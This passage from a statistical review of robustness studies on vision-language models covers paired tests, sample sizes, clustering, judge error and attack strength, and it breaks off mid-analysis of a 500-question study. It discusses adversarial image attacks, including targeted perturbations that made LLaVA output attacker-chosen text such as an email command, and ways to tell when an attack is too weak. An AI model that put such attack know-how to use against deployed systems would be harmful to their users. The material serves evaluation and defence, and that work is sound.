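The accuracy drop is the difference between accuracy on the clean images and accuracy on the altered ones. Both accuracies come from the same questions, and most questions get the same result both times. Combining the two standard errors as if the accuracies came from separate sets of questions therefore overstates the uncertainty in the drop.

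A paired comparison works with the change on each question instead. Give a question +1 if the model loses a right answer when the image changes, −1 if it gains one, and 0 if nothing changes. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains among $n$ questions, the average is the drop:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

The squares of these numbers add up to $b+c$, so the variance of one question's change is $(b+c)/n-(b-c)^2/n^2$. Dividing by $n$ and taking the square root gives

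$$SE=\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

Mild glass blur lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MMBench by 8.2 points. The printed figures imply that, out of 853 questions, the blur turned about 90 right answers wrong and about 20 wrong answers right. This gives a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95% interval of 5.9 to 10.6 points. If the researchers had used separate questions for the clean and blurred images, the interval's half-width would have been 3.3 points instead of 2.3, and they would have needed almost twice as many questions per condition to get the same precision.

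McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether there is any drop at all. If the blur made no difference on average, each changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test statistic is

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Here it is 70 divided by the square root of 110, or 6.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

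When few answers change, the exact version of the test compares the split between losses and gains with tosses of a fair coin. The ten-question example had three losses and one gain. Four tosses split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time, so those ten questions are no evidence of a drop. Even if every change is a loss, it takes at least six changes to reach the 5% level. Chandrahas's library uses the exact version when fewer than 25 answers changed.

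The same method can compare two models under the same attack. Here $b$ is the number of questions that only the first model gets right, and $c$ is the number that only the second gets right. Readers can't apply the method using only two published accuracies, because these give $b-c$ but not $b+c$. Miller therefore asks researchers to publish the paired difference with its standard error, and the correlation between the two models' scores. Publishing every question's score would be better still, since anyone could then compare a new model with an old one.

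Small differences between papers' scores are weak evidence unless the results can be paired image by image. On TextVQA, the FARE encoder scored 1.6 points higher than TeCoA in one sample of 500 and 0.3 points lower in another. At an accuracy near 10%, the 95% confidence interval for each score is about ±2.6 points, so the reversal is unsurprising.

### The smallest drop a test can find

Before running a test, researchers can calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is conventionally the smallest true difference that the test would find 80% of the time.

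A measured drop is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true drop is exactly that large, about half of all samples will fall short of the threshold by chance. For 80% of samples to pass it, the true drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. When a share $q$ of answers changes and the drop itself is fairly small, the standard error is about $\sqrt{q/n}$. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

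$$\delta\approx 2.80\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}.$$

| Questions | 5% of answers change | 15% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 10.9 points | 15.3 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 3.4 points | 4.9 points |
| 5,000 | 0.9 points | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |

The top left cell is "none" because 100 questions would yield about five changed answers, too few for significance even if all are losses.

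A small test that finds no significant drop is weak evidence of robustness. A test with 100 questions, where 15% of answers change, would miss a true drop of 8 points nearly half the time. Reporting the confidence interval makes this clearer than reporting "not significant", because the interval would still include drops of well over 8 points.

In a similar example, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, the example corresponds to two models whose scores differ on 11% of the questions.

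Many comparisons between defences involve smaller differences than this. Dual adversarial fine-tuning beat FARE by 1.5 points on 1,000 samples from VQA v2. If the two models disagree on 15% of questions, a study would need about 5,200 questions to reliably detect a true difference of that size.

Comparing two models' accuracy drops is harder than measuring either drop alone, because changes in both models' answers add noise. If 15% of each model's answers change, and the changes in one model are unrelated to those in the other, the 30% column applies. With 500 questions, the smallest difference between the drops that a study would usually detect is about 7 points. It would be smaller if both models tended to fail on the same images.

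Averaging several answers to each question sometimes improves precision with less effort than adding questions. Some models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Miller separates this noise from the variation between questions and suggests averaging to reduce it. In one example with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

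For multiple-choice questions, Miller suggests scoring the model by the probability it gives the right option, which removes the randomness of sampling answers without repeated runs. Sui and colleagues recorded such probabilities for Bench-C. Miller advises against making the model less random to steady the scores, because that changes the behaviour under test and can make scores vary more from question to question. For example, a question the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly might then always score 1.

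The direct-answer models in VLM-RobustBench always choose their most likely answer, so repeated runs would add no information. The two reasoning models answer partly at random, which adds error to their measured drops. Repeated runs would reduce this error.

### When no attack succeeds

If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no successes is

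$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. No failures in 100 trials is thus compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

Schlarmann and colleagues made no successful targeted attack on LLaVA with the encoder hardened at 4/255. For one target text, they had 0 successes on 25 images, which leaves an upper limit of 11%. For all six texts together, they had 0 of 150 and the limit is 2.0%. (These are one-sided limits. The upper ends of exact two-sided 95% intervals are higher, at 13.7% and 2.4%.)

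The 2% figure assumes that the 150 trials were independent, but the trials paired each of 25 images with six texts. An image that is hard to attack with "Sell your stocks" is probably harder than average to attack with the other texts too. If all six trials on each image had the same outcome, there would be only 25 independent results and the limit would go back to 11%.

The truth is probably between the two, but these trials can't show where, because without any successes we can't tell whether successes cluster on particular images. If the correlation between two trials on the same image were 0.5, the 150 trials would be equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the limit would be about 7%.

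The six texts are also a very small sample. More images would tighten the limit for these texts, but an attacker can choose any text, and a shorter or more natural sentence might be easier to produce.

These limits are far below the success rate against the original encoder, 150 out of 150. Even if only the 25 images count, the lower limit for that rate is 89%, so the trials clearly show that hardening helped against this attack. They don't show whether training at 4/255 protects better against targeted attacks than training at 2/255. The 2/255 encoder allowed 3 successes in 150, but if chance alone decided which of the two encoders failed on those three trials, the same one would fail on all three a quarter of the time.

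### Many answers from a few pictures

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tested whether altered photographs could make models output a phrase chosen by the attacker. They computed a perturbation for each combination of seven photographs, seven target phrases and three groups of models, which gave 147 altered photographs. They asked models the same questions about the clean and altered versions and collected 6,615 pairs of answers, or 945 pairs for each original photograph.

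Some content related to the target phrase appeared in 50 of the pairs, or 0.76%. If the pairs were independent, the Wilson interval would run from 0.57% to 1.00%. But Liu and Lao report that the successes were concentrated on images that look like screenshots or documents, so a set of seven photographs might have produced almost no successes, and a set of seven screenshots many more.

A standard formula shows how strongly such clustering matters. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers about the same picture and each picture has $m$ answers, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

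$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 945 pairs per photograph, a correlation of only 0.01 makes this factor 10.4. The 6,615 pairs would then carry about as much information as 630 independent pairs, and the interval would be about three times as wide.

The other main result, that the perturbation changed the answer in 66.4% of pairs, depends heavily on the choice of models. One of the four, BLIP-2, accounted for exactly a third of the pairs, and its answers showed no detectable change in any of its 2,205. For each of the other three, the answer changed in at least 99% of pairs. The 66.4% average therefore mostly reflects BLIP-2's share of the pairs and describes none of the four models. Even a correctly calculated, narrow interval around it would be of little use.

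The upper limit implied by BLIP-2's zero also depends on what counts as a trial. If all 2,205 pairs are treated as independent, the limit is 0.14%. But the attack changed no answers on any of the seven photographs, which puts the upper limit at 35% for the share of new photographs on which it would change at least one answer. Such a consistent result still suggests a structural cause rather than luck. Liu and Lao list several possible causes, including the reduction of the image from 448 to 224 pixels a side before BLIP-2 processes it, but they do not claim to know which is right.

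Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. For each picture, add up how far its answers lie above or below the overall average, and only then square:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{pictures}}\Big(\sum_{\text{answers}}(s-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The standard error grows when answers about the same picture tend to be right or wrong together, because their deviations add up. If the answers are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the standard error is close to what the ordinary formula gives.

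The correction can be large in ordinary benchmarks. When Miller applied it to real results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the standard error rose by only 10%. Chandrahas's library makes a similar correction by resampling whole groups of answers.

Neither method can make up for having only seven photographs, since both would have to estimate the variation between photographs from those seven. More photographs with fewer questions about each would have given much more information for the same number of answers.

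The transfer study by Li and colleagues gives a more precise estimate because it used 5,162 questions about 1,000 photographs. Under attack, GPT-5 scored 62.2%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.3 points if the questions were independent. A correlation of 0.2 between questions about the same photograph would raise the margin to 1.8 points, still small compared with the 19-point drop.

### The worst of 133 settings

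When researchers test many conditions and report the worst, they tend to pick one in which chance made the measured drop larger than the true drop. The reported figure therefore overestimates that condition's true effect on average. This bias is greatest when many conditions have similar true effects, because chance then determines which one looks worst.

The MMMU-Pro results show how large the bias could be. About 5.7% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, averaged over the nine direct-answer models and 133 settings. With 324 questions, that gives each drop in accuracy a standard error of about 1.3 points. The largest of 133 independent draws is typically 2.6 standard errors above the average. So if the settings did no real harm but answers changed just as often, the worst setting would still show a drop of about 3.4 points. The real figure would be somewhat lower,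 because all the settings use the same questions and their errors are therefore partly correlated.

The worst drop for the two Molmo2 models on MMMU-Pro is 5.6 points, and chance could account for a sizeable part of it. For four of the nine models, more than one setting ties for worst at the printed precision. For example, elastic distortion and upsampling both lower Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 7.4 points, but the summary of worst cases lists only elastic distortion.

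The bias matters much less on MMBench. High-severity upsampling was the worst setting for every model, with drops of 26 to 34 points, and only elastic distortion came close. The half-width for a drop of that size is 3 to 4 points, so the drop would remain after any reasonable correction.

A simple way to avoid the bias is to split the questions in half, find the worst setting on one half and measure its drop on the other. The second measurement is unbiased for the chosen setting, although it has a wider interval because it uses fewer questions.

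Significance tests need a similar correction. Testing nine models on 133 settings means 1,197 tests per benchmark, and at the 5% level about 60 would be significant even if no corruption had any effect. Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. The method sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and counts results as significant until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

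Chandrahas applied this to the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a text-only exam with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs. After correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. Without the correction, all three would have been significant, since simple unpaired tests give p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03.

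Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. A paired test on the models' actual answers would probably be more sensitive and might distinguish some of the models with neighbouring scores. But gaps of about a point were borderline even with 14,042 questions, so a study with 500 images is very unlikely to reliably rank defences that differ by that much.

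Small samples also make rankings of categories less reliable. Saxena and colleagues list the five MMMU-Pro subjects with the largest average drops, led by art at 4.75 points. With 324 questions across 30 subjects, each subject has only about 11. The researchers tested nine models on each question under 133 settings, but repeating a question nearly 1,200 times provides little information about other questions in the same subject. Picking the top five of 30 subjects then favours those that happened to get questions especially sensitive to perturbation.

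The same paper fits a straight line to show how the drop changes with model size in each family. The fit for Molmo2 has an $R^2$ of 1.00 because there are only two Molmo2 models, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

### Do fixed seeds remove sampling error?

Saxena and colleagues also count "monotonicity violations", cases where a milder version of a corruption does more damage than a stronger one. They record a violation if the performance drop shrinks by any amount from low to medium severity or from medium to high. They found violations in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, and took them as evidence that visible severity is a poor guide to difficulty.

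A single question can create a violation. Suppose the drops on MMMU-Pro are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 points as severity increases. The last two differ by one question out of 324, but the case counts as a full violation, and the rank correlation between severity and damage is only 0.5. Drops this small are common even at high severity, where about half of the model-corruption combinations on MMMU-Pro have a drop of one point or less, which is at most three questions.

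If severity had no effect and the three drops fell in random order without ties, five of the six possible orders would be violations, a rate of 83%. The rate on MMMU-Pro is 56.1%, well below that, so severity does have some effect there. But chance could still have produced many of the violations, and the count doesn't show which ones are real reversals.

The paper rejects this explanation, arguing that the corruptions are deterministic because the random seeds are fixed, so "observed violations reflect true model behavior rather than sampling variance". A seed is the number a program starts from when generating random choices, and the same seed always gives the same choices. One seed selected the questions, and another determined random details of the corruptions, such as where the noise falls in each picture.

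Fixing the seeds makes the results repeatable but doesn't make the sample representative. A program that simulates ten tosses of a fair coin might produce seven heads, and with the same seed it will produce seven heads every time. Similarly, a second run of VLM-RobustBench with the same seeds would reproduce every violation, but a different seed would choose other questions, and many of the violations could disappear.

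The argument is correct only for these particular questions and noise patterns, on which the direct-answer models did give more wrong answers at the milder setting. Fixed seeds also ensure that every model is tested on the same questions at every severity, which makes paired comparisons possible. But a claim about corruption in general has to hold for other questions too, and sampling error is the uncertainty about whether it does.

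A better count would include only reversals that a paired test can distinguish from chance, after correcting for the number of tests. The glass blur reversal is the most likely to pass, because most of the models lost more accuracy at low severity than at medium. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate samples would be, because all the models answered the same questions about the same blurred images.

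The unused four fifths of MMBench would make four more samples of about the same size, enough to check this. Testing only glass blur on them, at three severities and with clean images for comparison, would take about 14,000 answers per model, roughly an eighth of the number each model gave in the original MMBench test.

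## Which errors would a larger sample leave in place?

More images would not correct the errors caused by an attack that is too weak, a scoring rule that counts the wrong thing, a comparison on an unsuitable scale, or a benchmark whose images differ from those people will use. These systematic errors come from the method, so they stay the same size however many items a study tests. A larger sample narrows the interval around whatever the procedure measures, even if that value is wrong.

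Suppose an attack leaves a model with 50% accuracy on average, but a better attack with the same budget would leave 40%. The systematic error $B$ is 10 points. With $n$ questions and $p=0.5$, the typical distance between a study's result and the 40% is

$$\sqrt{B^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Suppose a model's true error rate is 40%, but a biased test gives 50% on average. A larger sample reduces the random error and leaves the 10-point bias in place, so the root-mean-square error is 11.2 points with 100 questions, 10.2 with 500 and 10.0 with 5,000. The 95% confidence interval becomes more misleading as the sample grows, because it includes the true rate about half the time with 100 questions but less than 1% of the time with 500.

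*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reports a similar result for hardened CLIP encoders tested as image classifiers at 4/255. Under ten steps of PGD, an encoder hardened by a method called TGA-ZSR kept an average accuracy of 15.8% across 16 complete datasets. It kept only 0.2% under another attack, which directly compares the score of the right class with that of the best wrong one. The FARE encoder's accuracy hardly differed between the two attacks (25.6% and 23.4%), so the first attack was weak against TGA-ZSR in particular.

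### Attacks that are too weak

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. A lower limit requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer. Such proofs are rarely feasible for large models and apply only to the specific images analyzed.

The number of attack iterations can change the result substantially. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA produce their target texts in all 150 trials with 10,000 iterations, but in only 89 (59%) with 500. With 500 iterations, the attack succeeded on 7 of 25 images when the target was a command to send an email, and on all 25 when it was "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore". At 4/255, 500 iterations were enough for every text. The number needed therefore depends on the budget and the target, and a number that was enough in one study may be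 too low in another. This comparison covered only the original encoder, so it doesn't show that 10,000 iterations are enough against the hardened encoders.

A weak attack can also exaggerate the benefit of a defence. Schlarmann and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo on 200 items per dataset, with a perturbation size of 2/255. They compared the single attack from their 2023 work with their later sequence of attacks, which aims at several answers in turn.

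| Test | Single attack | Sequence of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 accuracy, original encoder | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| VQA v2 accuracy, FARE encoder | 38.0% | 26.3% |
| Apparent gain from FARE | 31.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Caption score, original encoder | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Caption score, FARE encoder | 67.9 | 30.4 |
| Apparent gain from FARE | 62.2 | 29.1 |

Both attacks reduce the undefended model's performance to almost nothing, so testing an attack only on that model would not show how weak the attack is. FARE's apparent gain in caption score is more than twice as large under the single attack as under the other one.

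Low numerical precision can also weaken an attack. Calculations with 16-bit numbers need less memory than 32-bit ones, but they keep only about three significant digits and can round very small gradients to zero. PGD uses the sign of each gradient value to decide which way to change a pixel, so a zero gives it no direction. Waseda and colleagues describe 32-bit attacks as "significantly stronger", and Schlarmann and colleagues also found them stronger, but neither group gives a figure for the effect of precision alone.

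Schlarmann and colleagues save computation by starting with 16-bit attacks and using 32-bit ones only on the questions that survive. Waseda and colleagues used 32 bits throughout. In what appears to be the same test of LLaVA with FARE, at 4/255, they measured 29.9% on VQA v2 and 10.3% on TextVQA, while Schlarmann and colleagues had earlier measured 30.5% and 10.9%. The mixed design therefore seems to lose little, although differences between the samples could hide a gap of a point or two.

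In their study of dual adversarial fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues used more images than Schlarmann and colleagues but a weaker attack with fewer iterations. At 2/255, undefended LLaVA kept 7.7% accuracy in the larger test and 2.9% in the smaller one. The 95% interval around 7.7% is about 1.7 points either way, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. The weaker attack is the most likely cause, although the clean scores also differed by two points, so the set-ups were not identical.

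Attacks can also aim at the wrong part of the model. Cui and colleagues moved the vision encoder's output away from the name of the main object in each picture. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, this lowered the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on VQA v2 only from 78.4% to 64.4%, and they concluded that such models are fairly robust at answering questions. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the answers themselves, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored zero at half that limit.

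The same problem probably explains why Liu and Lao could not change any of BLIP-2's 2,205 answers at 16/255. They describe BLIP-2 as fully immune and suggest that its narrow connector between encoder and language model filters out the perturbation. But Cui and colleagues attacked another version of BLIP-2, with the same kind of connector, at 8/255. They asked it to describe each picture, then checked whether the description was closest to one of that picture's own captions. The attack reduced the share of descriptions that passed this check from 32.3% to 1.4%.

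Liu and Lao first computed an artificial image against several models, including BLIP-2, then used a separate network to convert it into noise for ordinary photographs. The conversion may have lost whatever affected BLIP-2. They point out that showing BLIP-2 the artificial image directly would test this, but they did not do it.

### How to tell that an attack is failing

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) lists checks based on mistakes in earlier studies of image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had already described several of those mistakes.

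| What should happen | What a failure implies |
|---|---|
| A larger budget never raises accuracy | The search misses perturbations that the smaller budget already allowed, or pursues the wrong goal |
| An unlimited budget breaks the model | The attack does not work properly, and its scores at small budgets are unreliable too |
| Doubling the iterations makes no difference | The search stopped too early, so the measured accuracy is too high |
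| Many steps do more damage than one | The search is stuck, or its steps are too large |
| Full access does more damage than a transfer attack | The gradients are misleading the attack |
| Random search finds no failures that the attack missed | The attack can be improved |

One of Cui and colleagues' experiments fails the budget check. They added a description of the right object to the prompt and asked BLIP-2 to name the main object in each picture. It scored 97.7% on clean images, 87.3% at 8/255 and 98.4% at 51/255. The attack did damage the encoder, cutting its own accuracy to 0.01% at the larger budget, but this was no longer a good way to make BLIP-2 answer wrongly. Cui and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 took the object from the prompt rather than from the ruined picture. The true worst-case accuracy at 51/255 can be no higher than the 87.3% at 8/255, because the larger budget allows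 every perturbation that the smaller one does.

The unlimited-budget check can be applied at a budget of 128/255, which is enough for an attacker to turn any picture solid grey. If a model still scores well above its no-image baseline at this budget, the attack was probably faulty. An attacker with a larger budget could substitute a picture with a different right answer and push accuracy lower. Fox and colleagues tested a budget of 255/255, so readers can apply this check to their results.

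Evaluators double the iterations because hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Passing this check shows only that the search has converged, possibly on a weak attack. Comparing different kinds of attack helps to detect this. In Paredes La Torre's online-shop experiment, for example, PGD with full access to Qwen2.5-VL did less damage to it than the attack computed on other models, so PGD was not finding the worst case.

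When researchers run several attacks, they should count a question as correct only if the model survives all of them. If $s(x,a)$ is the score on question $x$ under attack $a$, the right summary is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a s(x,a)\qquad\text{and not}\qquad \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s(x,a).$$

Suppose one attack makes a model fail questions 1 to 6 of a ten-question test, and another makes it fail questions 4 to 9. Each attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each question leaves only 10%.

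Carlini and colleagues stress that passing every check does not guarantee that a defence is robust. Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the weakness. For example, a defence might clean each picture with a step that the attacker cannot compute a gradient through. Athalye and colleagues got around such steps by running them normally but computing the gradient as if they had left the picture unchanged. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly.

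Researchers responded with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, but these were often not enough either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined, although the developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. The developers' most common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence.

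Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, and none of them protects a vision-language model, so their result can't be used to estimate how many defences for vision-language models would fail. It shows that a developer's own adaptive test is weak evidence that a defence works. Adversarial training, the basis of FARE and ΔCLIP, has a better record, and Athalye and colleagues judged that one well-known version did not depend on unusable gradients. But TGA-ZSR also uses adversarial training, and its accuracy fell from 15.8% to 0.2% under a different attack.

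### Scoring rules and judges

The scoring code for VQA v2 does not recognize synonyms, so it can exaggerate the damage from an attack. If a perturbation only changes a model's answer from "sofa" to "couch", the code can count the new answer as wrong. A more lenient rule accepts any output that contains the right answer, which can hide damage. This rule accepts "I can't see a cat" when the right answer is "cat", and "nothing" when the right answer is "no".

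Some studies count any changed answer as a success, without checking correctness. Liu and Lao argue that this confuses disrupting the model's answer with inserting content that the attacker chose. Their results differ greatly depending on which of the two counts as a success.

| What counts as a success | Share of 6,615 pairs of answers |
|---|---|
| The wording changed | 66.4% |
| A language model judged the answer substantially or completely different | 46.6% |
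| The answer contained anything related to the attacker's phrase | 0.76% |
| It contained the phrase or something of the same specific kind | 0.29% |
| It contained the phrase almost word for word | 0.03% |

The wording test counts an answer as changed if its similarity to the original answer is below 0.85. Similarity is $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total number of characters in both answers. "It is a sofa" and "It is a couch" have a similarity of 0.72, so they count as different. "There are 3 people waiting at the bus stop" scores 0.98 against the same sentence with an 8, so the test would miss that error. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the wording changed in every pair, but the judge found a substantial change in only 56%. The study also didn't test random noise of the same size, which might have changed many answers too.

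Even the two near-exact insertions are doubtful. Both came from one screenshot of computer code, and the attacker's phrase included a web address commonly used as a placeholder in documentation. Qwen2.5-VL had misidentified the screenshot as a web browser, so it may have produced the address without the attacker's influence. An unusual address would have been a better test.

The low insertion rate also applies only to this attack, which had to work for any question and survive the conversion into noise. Schlarmann and colleagues succeeded far more often by computing perturbations for each image on the model they attacked.

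A judge's mistakes matter most when the event is rare. If a judge detects a share $s$ of the real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then a true rate $p$ gives a measured rate of

$$m=sp+f(1-p).$$

Suppose the judge detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate would be 46%, which is close. If the true rate is 0.5%, the measured rate would be about 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate. Adding more images would make the 2.4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.5%.

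Liu and Lao compared their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 on about 100 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for inserted content and 0.64 for disruption. Liu and Lao call this calibration against a "human labeller", but Claude is another language model and could share some of DeepSeek's mistakes. The figures therefore measure agreement between two models, and DeepSeek's error rate against human labels remains unknown.

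They argue that their insertion rate is more likely too low than too high, because DeepSeek missed two borderline cases that Claude counted. But even if none of the 100 pairs in the sample were false alarms, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%, four times the 0.76% that DeepSeek reported. A simple control would be to search the answers for a phrase from a different attack. If election-related words appeared just as often when the attacker wanted to advertise a discount, they would not be evidence of insertion.

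### Points lost or share lost

The accuracy drop in points and the share of accuracy lost can rank two models in opposite orders. Here is an invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy under attack | 50% | 20% |
| Points lost | 30 | 20 |
| Share of clean accuracy lost | 37.5% | 50% |
| No-image baseline | 25% | 25% |
| Loss as a share of what the image added | 55% | 133% |

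Model A loses more points because its clean accuracy was higher. Neither ranking is wrong, because they measure different things. Points lost are the extra errors per hundred questions. The share lost is the proportion of clean accuracy that the attack removed, although it becomes unstable when clean accuracy is very low. Someone choosing a model for use under attack would mostly care about accuracy under attack, where Model A is far better.

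The choice of measure matters in real data too. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues with the FARE encoder at 2/255, OpenFlamingo's accuracy on VQA v2 falls from 46.1% to 23.6%, and LLaVA's falls from 68.3% to 40.7%. LLaVA loses about five more points but a smaller share of its accuracy, 40% against 49%. Part of the five-point difference could be sampling error. A larger sample would estimate the difference more precisely, but it would not show whether to compare the models by points lost or by share of accuracy lost.

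In a more extreme case, Cui and colleagues proposed replacing the question "What is the main object?" with separate questions about whether each of 20 possible objects is present. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with category labels, this raised LLaVA's clean accuracy from 28.1% to 90.6% and its accuracy at 8/255 from 10.3% to 58.5%. The new format looks nearly twice as fragile when the loss is measured in percentage points (32 against 18), but much sturdier when it is measured as a share of clean accuracy (35% against 63%). Limiting the choice to 20 objects also made the task easier, so the gain is not purely in robustness.

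To compare two models with different clean accuracy, one can use only the questions that both answer correctly on clean images. Both models then start at 100%, so the absolute and relative drops in accuracy are equal. The result applies only to those questions, which tend to be easier.

### Benchmarks, prompts and familiar images

A larger sample from one benchmark improves the estimate for that benchmark only. In tests by Waseda and colleagues, the TeCoA encoder kept 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, and FARE kept 20.0%. Both encoders were trained on ImageNet pictures, but only TeCoA used the labels. FARE averaged 22.4% across 16 other datasets, slightly ahead of TeCoA's 21.8%.

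However, that average depends on one dataset, PCAM. The task in PCAM is to decide whether a picture of tissue contains cancer, so there are only two answers. FARE scores 48.0% on it with or without an attack, as a model would if it gave the same answer to every picture. Without PCAM, TeCoA leads FARE by 21.8% to 20.7%. Testing more pictures from each dataset would not settle whether PCAM belongs in the average.

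Some benchmarks can hardly reveal damage to vision. In ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures, the text is often enough to find the answer. Cui and colleagues' attack at 51/255 lowered LLaVA's accuracy on these questions only from 71.6% to 64.8%, although it cut the encoder's accuracy at matching pictures with captions from 42.9% to 0.9%.

A larger sample would also leave in place errors that come from the choice of prompt. LLaVA named the main object correctly in 48.3% of photographs perturbed at 8/255, and in 73.6% after Cui and colleagues added a sentence describing the right object to the prompt. The added sentence largely gives the answer away, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that LLaVA recognized the objects better. But a study with a single prompt format could not show that its result might change by 25 points with another prompt.

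Language could have a similar effect. The questions in VQA v2 are in English, and a model that is weaker in another language might guess more in that language and so have less accuracy to lose when images are perturbed. Adding more English questions would not show this difference.

Training and testing on similar pictures can make a defence look better than it would elsewhere. Wang and colleagues trained their encoders on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and also used COCO as one of their tests. They retrained FARE on COCO too, so the comparison between methods was fair, but the scores may not carry over to other pictures. At 4/255, this version of FARE had a caption score of 45.2 on COCO and 16.1 on Flickr30k, another set of photographs. The ImageNet-trained version in the study by Schlarmann and colleagues scored lower on COCO (40.9) and higher on Flickr30k (22.8).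 Caption scores vary a lot between studies, but a difference in attack strength alone would probably have moved both scores in the same direction.

A model may also have been trained on the test pictures and their answers. Its clean accuracy would then be too high, but the measured accuracy drop could be too small or too large. The model might still produce memorised answers for altered pictures, which would make the drop too small, or the perturbation might prevent it from doing so, which would make the drop too large. Photographs taken after the model was trained would avoid this problem, but more questions from the same public benchmark would not.

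## What does one 500-image study show when its numbers are worked through?

Fox and colleagues' December 2025 study tested two open models on 500 questions, enough to show that perturbed images made both less accurate. The results don't establish the study's main finding, that Llama 3.2 Vision is more robust than LLaVA-1.5. More questions would not have helped much, because the attack was far weaker than earlier attacks on LLaVA and Llama was already failing on clean images.

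### Design and results

Fox and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 with Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta's first open model that accepts images. Llama has a larger image encoder than LLaVA, with 850 million parameters, and feeds image information into its language model through extra layers at several depths.

The study used 500 questions drawn at random from the VQA v2 validation set; the stated reason for sampling was the computation needed to attack the whole set. It ran untargeted PGD on both models, with full access to them, at six perturbation budgets. The attack took 5 iterations at 2/255, with steps of half a brightness level, and 30 iterations at 255/255, with steps of 16 levels. Both models ran at 16-bit precision. An answer counted as right if it matched any of the ten human answers, contained one of them, or was contained in one.

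| Budget | LLaVA accuracy, % | LLaVA drop, points | Llama accuracy, % | Llama drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4 | | 42.8 | |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 7.0 | 36.2 | 6.6 |
| 4/255 | 80.6 | 6.8 | 32.4 | 10.4 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 8.4 | 33.0 | 9.8 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 10.6 | 36.2 | 6.6 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 20.0 | 37.4 | 5.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 36.0 | 31.4 | 10.2 (from 41.6% clean) |

Fox and colleagues conclude that both models are vulnerable, even to changes that people would barely notice. They consider Llama more robust in this set-up, particularly at large budgets, because its drop levels off at about 10 points while LLaVA's keeps growing. They tentatively attribute this to Llama's design and much larger training set, and add that a model with higher benchmark accuracy is not necessarily more robust.

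The study lists several limitations: it used a subset of 500 questions, tested only one task and one type of attack, which had no chosen target, and did little to explore the attack's settings. It also calls for further work on why Llama scored so low on clean images.

### Sampling error in each drop

All 15 of the study's accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, as they must be if each of the 500 answers is marked right or wrong. The official VQA score gives partial credit and would have produced an odd last digit about half the time. The percentages therefore convert to whole numbers of questions. On clean images, LLaVA got 437 right and Llama got 214.

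The 95% margins of error on those clean scores are 2.9 points for LLaVA and 4.3 for Llama, close to the "±3-4%" that Fox and colleagues give. The margin for each drop depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which the paper does not report.

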